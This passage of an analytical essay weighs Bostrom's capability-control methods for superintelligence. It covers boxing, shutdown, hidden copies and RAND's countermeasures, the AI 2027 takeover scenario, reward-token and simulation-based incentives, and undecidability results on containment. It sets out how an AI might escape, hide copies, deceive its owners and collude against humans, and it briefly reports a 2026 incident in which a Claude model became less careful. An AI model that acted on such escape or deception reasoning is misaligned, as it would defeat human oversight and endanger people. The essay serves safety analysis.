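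Page 99 is open to this criticism. Bostrom says the details are unknowable, but he still concludes that a superintelligence would likely rearrange the Earth's resources to suit its goals. He limits this conclusion to cases where the AI has no intellectual equals and people haven't prepared effective safety measures. The conclusion depends heavily on these conditions, and the story doesn't include an estimate of how likely they are.

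A defender of Bostrom can say that the possibility of a takeover justifies precautions when everyone's life is at stake. That is a good reason to build a box, but it isn't enough to decide how much usefulness a project should give up for a stronger box. The right amount could be quite different if the chance of a takeover were 1% rather than 50%.

### Elephants, mice and culture

Bostrom opens his chapter by attributing humanity's dominance to a slightly larger set of mental abilities than other animals have. The computer scientist Ernest Davis (2014), in *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence*, thinks this proves much less than it seems to, because a much larger increase in brain size and complexity came before humans appeared and brought no such power. Bostrom expects a superintelligence to compare with people roughly as people compare with mice. Davis asks what would happen if the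 relation were more like that of an elephant to a mouse, since elephants are presumably much cleverer than mice but don't rule them.

Davis also accuses Bostrom of assuming that great intelligence brings "virtual omnipotence", enough to outwit eight billion people who object to extermination. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, replied in *Davis on AI capability and motivation* (2015) that Bostrom never makes claims this strong. MIRI is right about the wording, but Davis can still ask how much power a given gain in intelligence would bring, and the correction doesn't answer that.

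Several readers of *Superintelligence 8* thought human power came mainly from culture. People 20,000 years ago had fire, clothes and stone tools, and had spread over much of the planet, but they could do almost nothing that people can do today. Their brains were not very different from modern ones, but the stock of knowledge passed on by each generation has grown since then. One reader concluded that intelligence alone doesn't bring extreme power, though an AI that had also absorbed human culture might have it.

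If the cultural explanation is correct, Bostrom's opening claim is too simple, but the AI he describes is no safer. An elephant learns a little from its herd, and most of what it discovers is lost when it dies. A language model starts with much of what humanity has written down, and software can pass what it has learned to every copy at once. According to the cultural explanation, this kind of advantage made people powerful.

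Davis also argues that a machine that runs ten times as fast as another only saves time, because the slower one can do the same things if people wait ten times as long. This is true of solitary tasks such as proving a theorem, but in a conflict the other side can act while the slower machine is still thinking. An AI that thinks 100 times as fast as the security team has the equivalent of more than three months to plan its response to each day of their work. It still can't make a delivery arrive sooner or a chemical react faster, so the advantage would be largest in hacking and persuasion and smallest in building an industry.

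### Narayanan and Kapoor on power

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that people worried about superintelligence should measure power, meaning the ability to modify one's environment, instead of intelligence. Modern humans have far more power than their distant ancestors because of knowledge and tools, though their biology has changed little. Narayanan and Kapoor regard AI as another tool that will make the people who use it more capable. They see no useful sense in which an AI would be more intelligent than people working with the help of AI.

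They accept that chess is an exception, since a human partner can hardly do better than defer to the machine, but they expect few important tasks to be like chess. In many important tasks, human performance is already close to a limit that chance imposes on everyone. The result of an election, for instance, depends partly on events that nobody can foresee. A secret plan lasting several years depends on many such events, so Bostrom's AI would have this problem too.

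Narayanan and Kapoor also predict that AI won't be meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. The experiments with debaters and canvassers don't refute this, because the participants had almost nothing to lose by being persuaded. Narayanan and Kapoor had already objected to an earlier test with £20 at stake, arguing that people often give to charity voluntarily.

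Their comparison depends on whose AI is stronger. People with an AI assistant may well be a match for an AI of the same quality. But in Bostrom's story, the escaped system is the most capable in the world, and any assistants people still have are weaker or possibly on its side. If people come to defer to machines in security and strategy, as they already do in chess, people working with AI will be no more capable than the AI alone.

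*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to the essay, argues that gradual effects don't show that AI is an ordinary technology, because the effects may be gradual only at first. This objection seems fair, because outsiders would also see nothing unusual during a successful covert phase.

Narayanan and Kapoor are closer to Bostrom on containment than they sound. They complain that believers in superintelligence have given up on keeping power away from very capable systems and try to align them instead. They would rather limit each system's access to what its task requires, audit it, and install circuit breakers that stop it automatically. Bostrom's box is an extreme version of the same policy, but he trusts such limits less than they do because he expects the system to be cleverer than the people enforcing them.

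### Cutting the electricity

Clegg would pull the plug by hand, if necessary by shutting down the power station. Davis would put a device inside the machine, where the machine can't reach it, that cuts the power or sets off a small grenade when it receives a signal. He would also leave power grids and nuclear weapons to well-understood conventional programs. These precautions are sensible for a machine that hasn't escaped.

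Joshua Keating, writing for Vox, points out that current models already run in several data centres, and that a rogue AI would quickly copy itself to any servers it could reach. Stopping it might then mean shutting down large parts of the internet. Davis's grenade wouldn't destroy the copies on other servers.

An escaped AI would still depend on physical infrastructure. Gruetzemacher (2026) argues in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* that an AI needs data centres, networks, power, factories and robots to operate across the world, though it might survive in one region with fewer of them. Cutting off its access to these would contain it. Its opponents would then have to remove every copy before restoring access, because a single dormant copy could start the process again.

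Finding every hidden copy would be difficult. If there were 1,000 copies and searchers had a 99% chance of finding each one, the chance of finding them all would be 0.99^1000, or about 0.004%. To have a 99% chance of finding them all, they would need about a 99.999% chance of finding each one. But a large model on a disk does nothing until it has powerful hardware to run on, so guarding the data centres might be more practical than searching every disk, unless the AI had found a way to run on much smaller machines.

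For the worst case, Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, examined three measures that the United States could in theory take alone and at short notice:

- Nuclear explosions high above the Earth would send out pulses that damage electronics. Covering a tenth of the world's land strongly enough might take about 150 of them, buildings might shield the computers inside, and other nuclear powers could mistake the explosions for an attack.
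- Shutting down the internet would be very hard because it has so many alternative routes, and it would cut off essential services.
- A specialised AI could hunt the rogue one, but nobody has shown that this would work, and the hunter might get out of control as well.

In a study published by the think tank RAND, Vermeer concludes that none of them is likely to be reliable. The study leaves out local measures such as cutting power to particular data centres, so it doesn't count against Clegg's remedy in the first hours after an escape, when that remedy is most likely to work.

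Someone would also have to order a shutdown. One reader of *Superintelligence 13* thought that a global blackout lasting several days would stop an escaped AI but cause a long depression and millions of deaths. Few leaders would order that on a suspicion. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of an exercise in which participants played the US president's senior security advisers during a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. The participants wanted very different, incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or an AI. Many doubted that any effective response was possible once the agents had spread so widely.

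Gruetzemacher would prepare for a shutdown by installing physical controls, which only people can operate, for turning off energy infrastructure, and by securing food and medicine supplies that could survive a shutdown. If a blackout would do less harm, leaders would be more willing to order one, and an AI considering an escape would have to allow for that. In the calculation for the pi machine, this lowers *p*, the chance that an escape succeeds. Containing a superintelligence doesn't protect anyone from its owner. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds that defences at the point of attack would also help against a criminal or a government that deliberately used a superintelligence to attack.

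### If no AI is far ahead

The AI in Bostrom's story has no equals. To judge how realistic this is, he looked at six technology races between the United States and the Soviet Union. The gap between first and second place ranged from one month, for human spaceflight, to 60 months, for missiles that carry several independently aimed warheads. A lead of a few months would be decisive in a takeoff lasting days but would hardly matter in one lasting decades. Bostrom thinks such a lead might or might not be decisive if the takeoff lasts months or years.

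A leader might also decline to use its advantage. The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949 and didn't conquer the world. Bostrom gives several reasons why people hold back, including the cost, but doubts that these reasons would restrain an AI. One reason is mutual distrust. If 60 members of a group of 100 can seize power and shut out the other 40, then 35 of the 60 can do the same to the remaining 25, so everybody has a reason to respect the existing rules. An AI whose parts all want the same thing wouldn't face this problem internally, though any of its human helpers might reveal its plans.

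The best reason to think that an escape needn't end in a takeover is that, if there were several AIs of similar ability, the others could find the escaped one's copies and close the holes it used. Suppose it starts with 0.1% of the world's computing power and doubles its share every month. It would pass half after nine months, but after six it would have only about 6%, and the others would have had half a year to notice it.

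Using a balance of power among AIs as a defense relies on the other AIs taking people's side. They might instead make a deal with the escaped system and divide the gains. Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, assumes that AI systems will acquire substantial power and asks whether people would then lose theirs. They wouldn't necessarily, since two parties can both grow richer. But the loss becomes likely if the AIs want the land and electricity that people need, and a balance of power wouldn't by itself reserve any of these resources for humans.

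### *AI 2027*: a takeover without a break-out

The best-known recent scenario does end with such a deal. In *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors imagine an American company whose AI does most of its research. Staff find evidence that the AI is working against them, and the scenario then splits into two endings. In the "race" ending, a committee decides to keep using the AI because a Chinese rival is only months behind.

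The AI designs a successor that is loyal to it, and the successor makes itself so useful that the company and the government give it more and more authority. It secretly reaches an understanding with its Chinese counterpart while the two countries believe they have negotiated a peace. Robots build factories that build more robots. In 2030, when the AI no longer needs people and they have become an obstacle, it kills them with a new weapon.

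Another review of Bostrom criticizes Kokotajlo for giving no motive for that last step. Bostrom's convergent instrumental goals provide one, since people use resources and might one day interfere. In both stories, the AI also pretends to cooperate for a long time before the sudden end.

The two scenarios differ most in the middle. Bostrom's AI has to get past its guards and then run secretly on stolen or purchased computers, with perhaps one accomplice. The AI in *AI 2027* never has to break out, because its owners connect it to everything. It also takes years to build an industry openly, with help from governments. That makes the scenario easier to believe than Bostrom's at his weakest point, which is how an AI with so little human help could quickly build self-sufficient machines.

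The takeover in *AI 2027* is also easier to interrupt than Bostrom's. For most of the story, people could stop it by cutting the electricity or voting differently in the committee. In the other ending, the committee votes to slow down, and the company shuts the AI off and builds a safer one whose reasoning people can read.

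## Giving the system reasons to stay: rewards, social pressure and the simulation argument

Guards, tripwires and power cuts make escape harder, while incentive methods lead the AI to expect to do better by staying, even if a way out exists. Bostrom counts incentive methods as capability control because they change which actions serve the AI's final goal without changing the goal itself.

For some goals, an incentive has to be enormous to prevent escape. The pi machine would try to escape at any chance of success above 1/*k*, where *k* is how many times more digits it could calculate outside. If its owners reward obedience with hardware that doubles its output, staying is worth twice as much and the threshold rises to 2/*k*. If *k* is a thousand, the increase is only from 0.1% to 0.2%.

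*Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks* (Shulman, 2010) treats this comparison between cooperation and conflict as the key to whether an AI would attack. If an AI might beat humanity but can't be confident of it, an attack is less likely to succeed, and the AI has less reason to start one.

### Hanson's case for law

Bostrom's example of an ordinary incentive is a billionaire's charitable foundation (p. 131). Whatever the foundation's directors want, they obey the law to avoid fines, and they pay decent wages to keep their staff. One might hope that a superintelligence would behave well for similar reasons if it had to get along with everyone else. Bostrom calls this social integration.

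Robin Hanson has defended a version of this idea for years. When he asked his students what future robots they would want, most chose weak, stupid ones that would be easy to kill. In *Prefer Law to Values*, he compares this to choosing a country to live in because its people are sickly. Someone looking for a place to retire would want friends nearby, low prices and protection from thieves, and would hardly care what values the locals said they held. Hanson thinks people should judge machines the same way. Once machines are far more capable than people, people will have few skills to sell and will live on what they own. They could live comfortably if the machines respected their property, and Hanson thinks this could last if the machines used the same law to settle disputes among themselves.

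In *Seek Peace, Not Values*, a reply to David Chalmers, Hanson accepts that the machines' values would make some difference. But he points out that people already trade with foreigners whose values they don't share, and that similar tastes can cause conflict, as when two groups both want the few houses with a sea view. He proposes that people and machines live intermingled, under institutions that treat them alike. In *Chalmers Reply #2*, he also suggests that older generations could pay younger ones to keep certain loyalties. He thinks enforcing such contracts would be far easier than proving that a machine and all its successors will have benign values.

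The legal scholar Peter Salib makes a related proposal in the AXRP podcast interview *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety* (2025). He argues that AIs would be less likely to attack humanity if they could make contracts, own property and sue people. An AI has little to lose by rebelling if its owner can already take everything from it, but savings and enforceable contracts would give it a reason to keep the peace. Those rights would also let an AI openly buy the servers and hire the helpers that Bostrom's escaped AI has to acquire in secret.

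It is less clear why machines would keep to the law once they were much stronger than people. *Might law save us from uncaring AI*, whose author began as a sceptic and came part of the way towards Hanson's view, starts with the incentive to steal. Robbing someone seems worthwhile when their property is worth more than the cost of taking it plus the value of what the owner would have produced with it. Suppose a field is worth 100 to an AI, its human owner would produce goods worth 5 to the AI, and taking it costs 10. The AI gains 85 by stealing it. Hanson's shared law could raise that cost. If the theft made other AIs fear for their own property, and their reaction raised the cost to 200, the thief would lose 105.

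This protection fails if the AIs can agree that robbing humans doesn't count. People have often made such exceptions. European settlers in North America kept careful land titles among themselves while taking land from Indigenous peoples. Hanson's own remarks about wild animals are not reassuring either. He says people don't much like them because they don't obey the law and are hard to form productive relations with. Humans with nothing to sell could still obey the law, but they might not be much use as partners.

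A commenter on Hanson's post asked why engineers who could make a machine value obedience to the law wouldn't give it other good values too. Hanson can answer that the machines wouldn't need to value the law, because obeying it would be in their interest, but that is true only while somebody is strong enough to enforce the law.

### Bostrom's reply

Bostrom also argues on page 131 that courts and markets can't restrain an AI with a decisive strategic advantage, so social integration is no use if one project pulls far ahead during a fast or moderate takeoff. He thinks that unless takeoff is slow, rival projects might have to deliberately coordinate their progress to keep any of them from getting too far ahead.

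Even if a balance of power lasted, each AI could still spend its share of the world's resources on its own goal. Bostrom compares this to a billionaire letting a random word generator choose a foundation's mission, which would waste the money without endangering the species.

Bostrom's chapter on worlds with many AIs is more favorable to Hanson's view. On pages 165 and 166 he says that people's total wealth could grow even without a solution to the control problem, provided property rights held. For instance, if people's share of all wealth fell from 100% to 1% while the total grew a thousandfold, they would own ten times as much as before. But he worries that more efficient machines would find ways, legal or otherwise, to transfer that wealth to themselves. Hanson and Bostrom therefore disagree mostly about how quickly one AI could pull ahead and how long property law would survive afterwards.

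Social integration also conflicts with boxing. An AI has to own things, trade and talk to many people before it has a position in society to lose, and each of these activities needs a channel that a box would close.

Bostrom doubts that an AI living among people would come to share their values, as children do, because it would have an instrumental reason to keep its final goal from changing (p. 132). More recent proposals try to build in social behaviour from the start. In *Alignment is social*, Hadfield (2025) argues for designing AI to follow a society's shared norms as they change, instead of a fixed set of values, perhaps with the help of new digital institutions. Google DeepMind's *Solipsistic superintelligence is unlikely to be cooperative* (2026) criticises developers for training agents as if the world gave them feedback but never adapted to them. Training might avoid Bostrom's objection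 if it shaped the system before it had a settled goal to protect. But this would be motivation selection, and the system would no longer need an outside incentive to behave.

### Paying an AI in secret numbers

A project could also reward the AI, for example with extra computing power whenever its work passed inspection. The project would have trouble deciding how large a reward to offer without knowing the AI's goal. Bostrom estimates that about six billion galaxies could ever be reached. An AI that valued every galaxy equally would turn down a guaranteed galaxy for a one-in-a-billion chance of all of them, since that chance is worth six galaxies on average.

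In *Option control*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith says that rewarding an AI for cooperating probably also requires some success with other kinds of control, because otherwise the AI could get more of the reward more easily by taking it.

Bostrom would therefore give the AI a final goal that people can easily satisfy. In his simplest example, the AI wants nobody ever to press a certain red button in a bunker. The button can be made of Play-Doh and connected to nothing. The AI cooperates as long as it believes that cooperating makes people less likely to press the button.

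Bostrom's more developed scheme, on page 133, came from Carl Shulman. Before building the AI, the project generates a series of secret numbers, each of which opens a cipher built into the AI's motivation system. The AI wants to receive these numbers, called reward tokens, more than anything. The project hands them out at a steady rate while the AI behaves, and stores the rest where it can destroy them quickly if the AI tries to seize them. Wireheading wouldn't help the AI, because it wants the tokens themselves, not the belief that it has them.

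Each token gives the AI a hundredth as much utility as the one before. If the most utility the AI could ever get is 1, the first token gives it 0.99. The second gives 99% of what remains, or 0.0099, and the third gives 0.000099. The utility of all the tokens adds up to 1.

Suppose the AI believes that each token has less than a 1% chance of being lost if it cooperates, but that defecting carries at least a 2% risk of losing the next one. Defecting here means doing anything other than its best for its owners. The two options then compare as follows:

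- If the AI cooperates, it receives each token with a probability of at least 0.99. Since all the tokens together are worth 1, cooperating is worth at least 0.99.
- If it defects, it receives the next token with a probability of at most 0.98. Even if it then gets every later token for certain, those are worth only 0.01. Defecting is therefore worth at most 0.98 × 0.99 + 0.01 = 0.9802.

The AI does better by cooperating. After it receives the first token, the stakes are a hundred times smaller, but cooperating is still the better choice.

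The scheme depends on the tokens falling steeply in value. With ten tokens worth 0.1 each, defecting could be worth as much as 0.98 × 0.1 + 0.9 = 0.998, more than 0.99. An AI with that goal might risk the next token to secure the other nine. In Bostrom's version, the AI cares so little about the later tokens that no long-term plan to secure them is worth a small risk today.

### One percentage point of distrust

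The AI also has to believe that its operators will give it the promised reward. Bostrom notes that it might doubt this because the operators could change their minds, raise the standard, overlook good work or become unable to deliver.

If such doubts add *d* to the AI's 1% risk of losing each token, cooperating is worth 0.99 − *d*. This falls below 0.9802 when *d* exceeds 0.0098, just under one percentage point, and most employees have more doubt than that about whether their employer will keep every promise. Distrust need not lower the value of defecting, because an AI that steals the tokens doesn't depend on anyone's promise. The AI might still cooperate, since 0.9802 is only the most that defecting could be worth, but the calculation no longer shows that it will.

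A project could widen the margin by guarding the tokens better. If an attempt to steal them had a 50% chance of destroying the next token, defecting would be worth at most 0.5 × 0.99 + 0.01 = 0.505. The AI would then cooperate even if it expected its owners to cheat it nearly half the time. The scheme therefore depends heavily on containing the numbers as well as the AI, and that containment has the usual weaknesses. Bostrom notes that traces of a number might survive in somebody's brain or in the device that generated it, and a guard might hand the numbers over.

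The goal also has to be almost exactly right. After two tokens, only 0.0001 of the AI's possible utility is left. If a design error made the AI care about anything else, even with a weight of 0.001, that concern would now matter ten times as much as all the remaining tokens. Developers of language models have no way to specify a goal this precisely. Even a perfect token system would reward whatever the operators judged to be good work, so they would still have to recognise a secretly harmful answer.

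### An AI that may be simulated

An AI might be unable to tell whether its world is real or a computer simulation run by a more advanced civilisation, and so might behave in ways it expects the simulators to reward. Bostrom calls this anthropic capture (Box 8, pp. 134–135). It requires no payment to the AI and no channel for communicating with it.

Bostrom argues that an early superintelligence should take seriously the possibility that it is in a simulation. It uses only a small part of one planet's resources, so an advanced civilisation could simulate a great many like it with little of its own computing power. If there were 99 simulated AIs for every real one, all with the same evidence, an AI that knew nothing else should think it 99% likely that it was simulated.

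How this affects its behaviour depends on its goal. Bostrom's example of an easily satisfied goal is to bring 45 virtual paperclips into existence. The table compares an AI with that goal to one that wants as many paperclips as possible, using invented numbers and assuming that simulators reward only cooperation:

| Situation | Chance of getting 45 virtual paperclips | Paperclips for an AI that wants as many as possible |
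|---|---|---|
| Real world, AI cooperates | 95% | 1 million |
| Real world, AI takes over | 99% | 10^30 |
| Simulation, AI cooperates | 100% | 10^12 |
| Simulation, AI tries to take over | 0% | 0 |

If the modest AI thinks there is a 10% chance that it is simulated, cooperating has a 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 100% = 95.5% chance of success, and a takeover has a 0.9 × 99% = 89.1% chance. The AI therefore cooperates, as it would at any probability of simulation above about 4%.

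The maximiser would try to take over even if it were 99% sure that it was in a simulation, because the remaining 1% chance of a real universe is worth 10^28 paperclips on average, compared with about 10^12 for cooperating. It would cooperate only if it put the chance of being in the real world below one in 10^18. Its actions in a simulation would hardly affect its goal, so it acts as though it were in the real world.

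Bostrom concludes that for an AI with a modest goal, imaginary simulators might prove "a stronger restraint than a two-foot-thick solid steel door", even if the AI could take over the world. Such a restraint is useful because a modest goal alone doesn't make an AI safe. The AI that had made its million paperclips kept expanding to remove a tiny doubt about whether it had succeeded. It had so little to gain from expanding that even a small chance of punishment by simulators could be enough to stop it.

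The philosopher Adam Elga examined a similar case in 2004. Dr Evil, safe in a fortress on the moon, is about to destroy the Earth when he receives a message from philosophers. They have made a perfect duplicate of him in a replica of the fortress, and if the duplicate doesn't surrender, they will torture him. Dr Evil can't tell whether he is the original or the duplicate. Elga concluded that Dr Evil should surrender, though he wasn't entirely comfortable with this.

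### What the simulators would have to be like

Dr Evil at least knows what his simulators want. An AI would have to guess, and anthropic capture works only if several things are true:

- The AI thinks there are many simulations that it couldn't distinguish from reality.
- It remains uncertain for as long as people need its restraint.
- It expects simulators to reward cooperation with its makers more than escape.
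- It lets the expected rewards influence what it does.

Nobody can observe what advanced civilisations simulate, so an AI would have to rely on general arguments. *A neglected alignment strategy* suggests that the simulators could be the AI's own developers, who would sensibly run many simulated tests before releasing it. That is plausible, but a superintelligence might well recognise a test built with the technology of its own time. If it did, the argument would have to rely on simulators far more advanced than the developers.

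An AI's uncertainty about whether it is in a simulation might not last either. In a draft essay, *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (2024), Bostrom observes that some selfish reasons for following moral norms depend on a kind of uncertainty that a better-informed civilisation might lose. He was writing about humanity's future, but the same applies to an AI. An AI that had already filled a galaxy with machines might reasonably think that nobody would bother to simulate so much, and stop behaving well.

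The weakest point of the simulation argument is that an AI could conclude it is probably simulated and still not know what the simulators want. They might be historians who never interfere, or descendants of a paperclip-making AI who admire a takeover. If the AI thought they were as likely to reward escape as cooperation, the two possibilities would cancel out. *Message to Any Future AI* argues that simulators are testing AIs for benevolence towards humans, partly because a friendly superintelligence would want to test young hostile ones. Simulators descended from humans would also have some reason to care how an AI treated people, so the possibilities may not balance exactly, but that is a weak reason to trust a superintelligence.

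The Anthropic incidents of 2026 are a warning. A Claude model talked itself out of believing it was on the real internet, and this apparently made it less careful, because hacking was the task in the simulation it had been told about.

In the 2024 essay, Bostrom includes simulators in what he calls the cosmic host, the beings whose preferences dominate on the largest scale. He argues that a new superintelligence should respect any norms they share, and expects those norms to favour AIs that are modest and cooperative. This could support anthropic capture, but he also suggests that the host may want humanity to build superintelligence, and says it may be arrogant for humans to insist on their own norms. A superintelligence persuaded by the essay could decide that the host would like it to leave its box.

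*What can we say about the cosmic host* (2026) questions the assumptions behind the essay, including that advanced civilisations are rational, can coordinate and have stable preferences about distant places. Some civilisations might prefer to hide, or might not care what others do. Anthropic capture could work without shared norms, as long as enough simulators reward the right behaviour. But those simulators must want to influence the AI, and Bostrom accepts that the purpose of a simulation might rule out interference.

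The AI might also commit itself, before learning anything about the outside world, to ignoring every threat from a simulator. Simulators who foresaw this would have no reason to make threats. A reward is harder to resist this way, because an AI that ignored one would only give up something it wanted.

Habdank (2026), in *A testable framework for AI alignment*, proposes teaching AI to believe that simulators are watching it. He draws on forensic psychology, where belief in constant observation and certain consequences reduces antisocial behaviour in people with psychopathy. The belief might influence a system that accepts what its training teaches it. But a superintelligence could examine the belief, and would know that its developers had a motive for teaching it even if it were false.

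### Buying one planet

In *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, Matolcsi (2024) tries to make the argument work even on a maximiser. He proposes that if humanity builds a friendly superintelligence and spreads through the universe, it should simulate many worlds in which an unfriendly AI takes over. Humanity would give ten real planets to any AI that spares the humans in its simulation. An AI that took over in the real world would have to consider that it might be in one of those simulations.

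By sparing the Earth, such an AI gives up one planet if its world is real and gains ten if it is simulated. If the probability that it is simulated is *s*, the expected gain exceeds the expected loss when 10 × *s* is greater than 1 − *s*, which means any *s* above 1/11, or about 9%. This can influence a maximiser because the reward consists of real planets and the AI gives up so little. Matolcsi also requires the AI to change its own code so that it will never harm the humans, and to do this before it becomes intelligent enough to find out whether it is simulated.

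At the break-even point there is one simulated AI for every ten real ones, so the friendly civilisation gives up ten planets to save ten. With a larger reward it would need fewer simulations but would give up the same number of planets. Matolcsi accepts this exchange because he would rather save people's lives than use every planet as efficiently as possible.

Nate Soares has objected that humanity might succeed in too few worlds to make up for those where it fails. Suppose success requires 75 coincidences, each with even odds, and quantum physics produces a separate world for every outcome. Only about one world in 4 × 10^22 would then succeed, and its people would have less than one star to offer for each world that failed. Matolcsi doubts that the odds are so bad. He also argues that one can calculate them from 200 years ago, when history could still have gone many other ways.

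His proposal is meant for an AI that has already escaped and taken over, and it lets the AI keep the rest of the universe. Persuading a maximiser to stay in its box would take a far larger reward, because the simulators would have to compensate it for everything it could have taken. If it thought its world was equally likely to be real or simulated, they would have to offer it more than the whole reachable universe.

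## Can containment be proved, or its failure estimated?

Every defence against escape can fail, so careful developers would want a proof that their AI will never harm anyone, or at least an estimate of how likely containment is to fail. In a 2016 preprint, *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, the computer scientist Manuel Alfonseca and five colleagues argue that such a proof is mathematically impossible. They base their argument on a 1936 result about ordinary programs.

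### From halting to harm

Some programs finish and others run forever. A program that counts to ten finishes, while one that searches for an even number ending in 7 never does. Alan Turing proved that no program can sort all programs correctly into these two groups. In simplified form, the proof goes like this:

1. Suppose someone has a perfect halting checker. Given any program and any input, it correctly answers "halts" or "runs forever".
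2. They use it to write a contrary program. This takes the code of some program as its input and asks the checker what that program would do if it received its own code. If the answer is "halts", the contrary program runs forever. If the answer is "runs forever", it halts.
3. They run the contrary program on its own code. Whatever the checker answers, the contrary program does the opposite, so the checker is wrong. A perfect halting checker therefore can't exist.

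Alfonseca and colleagues then suppose that someone has a perfect harm checker, which correctly answers whether running a given program would harm people. Anyone could use it to find out whether an ordinary program T halts:

1. Write a second program that first runs T, cut off from the outside world, and then does something harmful, such as opening a dam's floodgates.
2. Ask the harm checker about the second program, without running it.
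3. If the answer is "harmful", T halts, because the second program reaches the floodgates only after T has finished. If the answer is "harmless", T runs forever.

Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligence could run any program. They call it containable if some strategy stops it whenever it would do harm and lets it act otherwise. That strategy would need a perfect harm checker. Such a checker would solve the halting problem, which no program can do, so it can't exist.

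The second half of this definition matters a lot because a project can easily stop all harmful actions by stopping all actions. The theorem rules out only a filter that stops every harmful action and lets every harmless one through. In the 2021 journal version, Alfonseca and colleagues write "total containment" where the preprint had "containment", and add that people may have to accept a small but positive error rate.

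### Any program and this program

The theorem has little to do with intelligence, since it applies equally to phone apps. Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that people use their phones every day without any proof that an app won't start a nuclear war. They doubt that the same practical confidence would be justified with a superintelligence. That doubt is reasonable, but it doesn't come from the theorem.

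*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, objected that a project needs to know about one particular program, not all programs. Similarly, Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement.

The busy beaver problem, which Alfonseca and colleagues used to illustrate the difficulty, has since become a good example for the other side. It asks how long a very simple computer with a given number of internal states can run before it halts. Answering it means working out which machines of that size never halt. In 2021 nobody knew the answer for five states, and about 40 machines remained undecided. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) settled it by determining whether each of 181,385,789 machines halts, with a computer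 checking the proof. The longest run that ends takes 47,176,870 steps.

No universal checker can exist, so they used a collection of limited ones, each good at recognising certain kinds of behaviour. *Turing machines deciders, part I* (Blanchard, Deka and colleagues, 2025) describes such programs as answering "halt", "nonhalt" or "unknown". Most of them look for a set of situations that includes the machine's starting point, contains no halting, and has no way out. Finding such a set proves that the machine runs forever, without anyone having to watch it run. Thirteen machines needed individual proofs. One of those falls into a repeating pattern only after more than 10^51 steps, so testing could not have revealed the pattern.

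For some six-state machines, though, whether they ever halt already seems to depend on very hard mathematics, and an AI model is enormously larger. The busy beaver result shows that millions of particular cases can be solved even when no general method can solve every case, but not that a superintelligence would be one of the solvable ones.

CSER also suggested building an AI that doesn't run arbitrary programs. That looks less practical now that AI agents routinely write and run new programs. A better answer is that engineers can prove things about a container without predicting what the program inside it will do. For example, they have proved that at least one operating system works as specified, even though it can run any program. If such a system gives a program no access to the network, the program can't send a message that way, however clever it is. The proof assumes that the hardware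 behaves as described, so it wouldn't cover Bostrom's radio waves.

### What a cautious checker costs

A checker can avoid passing anything harmful by rejecting every program it can't prove safe. Its only mistakes are then to reject harmless programs. The software that screens extensions to the core of the Linux operating system works this way. Pérez-Acle (2026) examines the drawbacks of this caution in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*.

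Running a program long enough reveals any forbidden action it will take, but cannot prove that it will never take one. Pérez-Acle describes a program that tests the even numbers above 2 one by one and opens a safe if it finds one that isn't the sum of two primes. The program is harmless exactly if Goldbach's conjecture is true. Nobody had proved the conjecture when Pérez-Acle wrote in November 2026, so a cautious checker would have to reject the program. A later proof could reverse that decision. A similar program that opens the safe if it finds a counterexample to Fermat's last theorem became provably harmless in the 1990s, when Andrew Wiles proved the theorem.

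Every cautious checker also has to reject some harmless programs forever. One example is a program that opens the safe if this checker certifies it and otherwise does nothing. Certification would make the program harmful, so a cautious checker never certifies it, and the program stays harmless. This program is useless, however, and the mathematics doesn't show that a cautious checker must reject many useful ones.

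Pérez-Acle measured the loss on very small examples. Careful methods determined whether a program was safe for 98.2% of all 483,641 programs of up to four instructions in one simple language, and made no mistakes. A cruder rule, which rejects any model that contains the forbidden action, accepted 72% of the safe models with three states but only 47% of those with five.

Nobody currently knows how to prove that a large AI model will never produce a harmful plan, so a checker that required such a proof would reject every large model. It makes more sense to check what the AI produces, as with the oracle that submits only formal proofs, though that excludes most of what people want from a superintelligence.

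Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, propose designing AI so that it always halts. If a program has a fixed time limit, a checker can always get an answer by running it in isolation until the limit. But Pérez-Acle proves that no checker can be both much faster than this and always right, because someone can write a program that runs the checker on itself and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts. Random programs rarely cause this problem, but a superintelligence that wanted to get out might write one that does. A cautious checker could reject such a program.

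A superintelligence might also rewrite itself. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, proves that no algorithm can decide in general whether a system that is safe now will still be safe after its next change. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that only a system whose behaviour has stopped developing can remain certified as safe. This seems too strong, because a project could refuse to install any new version that lacked a proof of safety. The system could still change, though it would lose every improvement that nobody could prove safe, which might be most of them.

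### Harm is not a line of code

Even a checker that could solve the halting problem would need a definition of harm. In the proof, harm is one labelled action that a program either takes or doesn't. Pérez-Acle likewise describes the forbidden operation as "a specified event, not a model of harm".

Suppose a confined AI writes a recipe for a pesticide. Whether the recipe harms anyone depends on who reads it, where they spray the pesticide and whether the farm workers wear masks. The checker would have to predict what these people do in addition to what the program does. If the pesticide saved a region's harvest but made ten workers ill, somebody would also have to decide whether that counted as harm.

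Engineers can prove narrower claims, for instance that a program never uses the network card, but a system trying to escape could use any route those claims don't cover.

Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, accepts that people can fully verify a fixed program that plays tic-tac-toe. He argues that they can't fully verify a superintelligence, and that partial safety isn't enough when humanity's existence is at stake. But a box that fails one time in a thousand is much better than one that fails one time in ten, and a project needs estimates of these failure rates to choose between them.

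### A fault tree for superintelligence

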